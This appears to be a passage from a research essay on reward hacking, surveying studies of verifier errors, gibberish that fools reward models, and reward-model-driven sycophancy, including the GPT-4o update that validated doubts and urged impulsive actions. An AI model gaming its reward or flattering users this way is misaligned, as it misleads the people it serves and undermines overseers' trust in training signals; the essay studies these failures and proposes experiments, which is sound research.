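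The ambiguous questions also may not have been borderline for people. A language model assigned the risk labels, and the researchers counted every low- or medium-risk question as ambiguous. People might almost all agree that some low-risk questions deserve an answer. The judge was also a model, and it saw the risk label and a reference response that another model had written. Someone who thinks medium-risk questions call for a refusal would have counted fewer responses as hacking. Since the rewards in this comparison were hand-written rules, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reward model trained on human choices would put the boundary in the wrong place.

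Results with a third reward suggest that unreliable checks are especially harmful on ambiguous questions. This reward gave extra points for mentioning objects in the image, which a model can do without using them to answer the question. For the smallest model, hacking was 27.7% on clean questions, slightly higher than under the answer-aware reward, and 36.7% with ambiguous ones. In an experiment on charts, using a large vision-language model to check whether answers fitted the image reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the better result to the more reliable check, although the task was also different.

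### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect hacking at boundaries. They cite a proof that training naturally focuses on ambiguous prompts, and add that these prompts are the most vulnerable to hacking. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026), the work they cite, describes common training methods as focusing on ambiguous prompts, but it means prompts on which the model succeeds about half the time.

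The focus follows from simple algebra. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. The average reward is p, so a correct answer is 1 − p above average and a wrong one is p below it. Correct answers make up a share p of the total and wrong ones a share 1 − p, so each group contributes to the update in proportion to

p × (1 − p).

This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. GRPO, the algorithm used for the results on ambiguous questions, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, its weights are therefore the square roots of these values, 0.50 and about 0.22.

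None of this depends on whether people find a case borderline. One task in Heckel and colleagues is to write an equation that makes 952 from the numbers 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100. An equation is either right or wrong, but the prompt counts as ambiguous if the model solves it half the time. Conversely, if a model always gives the car seller's misleading answer and a judge always accepts it, p is 1 and the prompt has no weight, however much people disagree about the answer.

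The two meanings can coincide. A model may sometimes answer and sometimes refuse a question that people also find borderline, and if the judge accepts only one of these responses, p will be near a half. Training would then give the question a lot of weight, so an error by the judge would have a large effect. This mechanism is plausible but still needs evidence. Heckel and colleagues studied how quickly models learn to solve problems with checkable answers, and they recommend giving more weight to problems that the model usually fails. On the number puzzles, this raised the final success rate from about 74% to 80%.

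### High scores for gibberish

Some errors are far from the boundary of any human category. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to search for meaningless text that reward models would score highly. Their main target was an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. On 100 prompts, reference answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points, while the gibberish averaged 33.6 with one version of the search and 43.8 with another. All 800 texts from the second version outscored the reference answers to their prompts.

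The texts were strings of repeated fragments in several languages. They are clearly not borderline cases of help, so a slightly misplaced boundary can't explain these errors. Random strings averaged −3.4 points and none outscored a reference answer, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to strange input in general. Being off-distribution made large errors possible, but finding the ones that raised the score required a search.

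The search had no KL penalty, which makes it very different from ordinary training. Long gibberish is usually very improbable under the base model, like the extreme text that Kwa and colleagues found, so a KL penalty would probably steer training towards errors in more ordinary text.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes detecting reward hacking during training by measuring how far responses lie from the usual ones in the reward model's internal space. The method depends on hacked responses being outliers. It should work well for gibberish, but a misleading sentence about a used car might look normal and go undetected.

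### Accepted errors that spread

Training finds errors more easily when a model already makes them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training against a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. They define a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In their model, the verifier accepts every correct answer and gives hacks the same reward, but the share of hacks among accepted answers can still grow.

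If q is that share, they prove that it grows exactly when

leakage + q × D > 0.

D, which is never negative, measures how differently changes to the network affect the probabilities of hacks and of correct answers. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

In the simplest case, there is one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and D is 2, so hacks gain on correct answers only if q is above one half. Training favors whichever accepted answer is already more common. In a real network, answers share features, which changes the threshold. Suppose rejected answers are curt, correct ones are polite and hacks are even more polite. As the model learns to be polite, the probability of hacks rises most, so they can grow even from a small share.

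Moya and colleagues found both patterns in simulations of simple choice problems. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

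Severe hacking doesn't require a vague category, since a wrong digit is not a borderline case of a right one. But the experiment also suggests why errors at a category's boundary might matter. Misleading truths are ordinary sentences that a language model may produce often. If a judge accepts them, they could make up a large share of accepted answers from the start of training, whereas gibberish starts near zero. On this account, boundary errors are dangerous because they are already common in the model's output, and an equally common error far from any boundary would be just as dangerous.

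The same researchers prove that a complete record of prompts, answers and verifier verdicts can't show which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. Extra checks of correctness help. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers to test prompts were correct. A developer likewise needs new human verdicts to find boundary errors in a judge of honesty, because the judge's own scores can't reveal them.

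### When agreement earns the reward

Reward models' preference for agreeing with users is a more realistic test, because the errors come from learned judges. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a false belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

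They then sampled many responses from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the rest. So the reward model's error, measured in advance, predicted which way optimisation would shift behaviour.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement scores 0.5 points higher than correction. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. If correction scored 0.5 points higher instead, agreement would fall to 14%. The change also depends on the starting rate, and even a sizeable error has little effect if the model almost never agreed before training.

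These are mostly clear failures, since whether a response endorses a false answer to a trivia question is rarely a matter of opinion. Shapira and colleagues trace the error to human preference data in which annotators prefer agreement too often, perhaps because they find it more supportive or share the user's mistake.

A similar problem appeared in a deployed system when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model had tried to please users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

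*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in a preliminary trial preferred the responses of a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off and, according to three employees, set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the behaviour slightly off. After the release, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

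Taken alone, that reply could be a borderline case of help, since some people would consider it harmless encouragement and others would want a warning about the money. Urging someone to act impulsively in anger is much harder to see as borderline. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The worst responses clearly failed to help, but users still rewarded them, because people give a thumbs-up to responses they like, even ones that don't serve them well.

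Borderline cases may still have contributed. Many of the ratings could have come from pairs of acceptable responses in which the warmer one was slightly more popular. A reward that learned "warmer is better" from these reasonable ratings would wrongly keep rising as warmth turned into flattery, just as a linear score ranks an elaborate fraud above an ordinary lie. Alternatively, users may have rewarded plain flattery. Telling these explanations apart would require the rated conversations and independent judgments of how helpful each response was. The update also changed several things at once, so even the claim that the thumbs-up signal contributed rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis.

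### An experiment that would isolate the boundary

None of these experiments combines a learned judge, human measurements of a category and a change to the judge only at the category's boundary. To run one that does, researchers could first build a fixed pool of responses by writing 200 prompts in which a speaker, like the car seller, is tempted to mislead someone, and sampling 50 responses to each from a language model. People from a named population would rate how good an example of dishonesty each response is, and others would answer yes or no when asked if it is dishonest. Some would answer again a few weeks later, to separate settled disagreement from uncertainty. Another group would rate the overall quality of each response, so that the researchers could tell whether an error concerned honesty or something else, such as length.

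The next step is to correct a reward model's errors in some places and leave them elsewhere. A simple comparison of borderline and clear cases would not be enough, because errors among the highest-scoring responses have the most influence on the result, whether or not those responses are borderline. The researchers would therefore need four corrected versions of the judge:

- one with corrections to borderline responses that it scores near the top,
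- one with corrections to borderline responses that it scores in the middle,
- one with corrections to clear cases that it scores near the top,
- one with corrections to clear cases that it scores in the middle.

Each version should remove the same total amount of error. The researchers should also match the corrected responses for length and for probability under the base model, so that familiar wording doesn't explain the result.

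With a fixed pool, researchers could make these corrections by changing the recorded scores, then select the highest-scoring of 2, 5 or 20 responses under each version of the scores and look up the human ratings of the selected responses. If borderline status matters in itself, correcting the top-scoring borderline responses should improve honesty more than correcting equally high-scoring clear cases. If only rank matters, the two corrections should help equally, and both should help more than correcting responses with mid-range scores.

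Training would be a harder test, because the model could produce responses that nobody has rated. The researchers would have to add a correction to the reward model's score that applies only where a second model predicts that people would disagree. Retraining the reward model would be riskier, since it could change scores far from the boundary, as happened when extra training to reduce one bias made others worse. Even with the correction, the model being trained could learn to exploit the second model's errors, a problem that Shapira and colleagues also raise about automatic detectors of agreement. The researchers could collect new human ratings during training to check whether the correction was still working.

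Researchers should also use the same starting model, prompts and algorithm for every run, and compare runs at the same KL. They should not use KL to compare reinforcement learning with selection, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL to achieve a similar effect. The people rating the responses should not know which judge each one was optimised against. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 5.5 points that ambiguous questions added would require about 1,300 rated responses per judge. Each judge would also need several training runs, to allow for differences between runs.

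A further version could keep the scores of clear cases fixed and train the judge on human similarity structure to change how it represents borderline ones. Similar training made language models more robust to adversarial prompts. If this reduced hacking on new kinds of half-truth more than correcting individual scores did, it would be evidence that how the judge represents honesty matters, as well as the scores it gives to particular responses.
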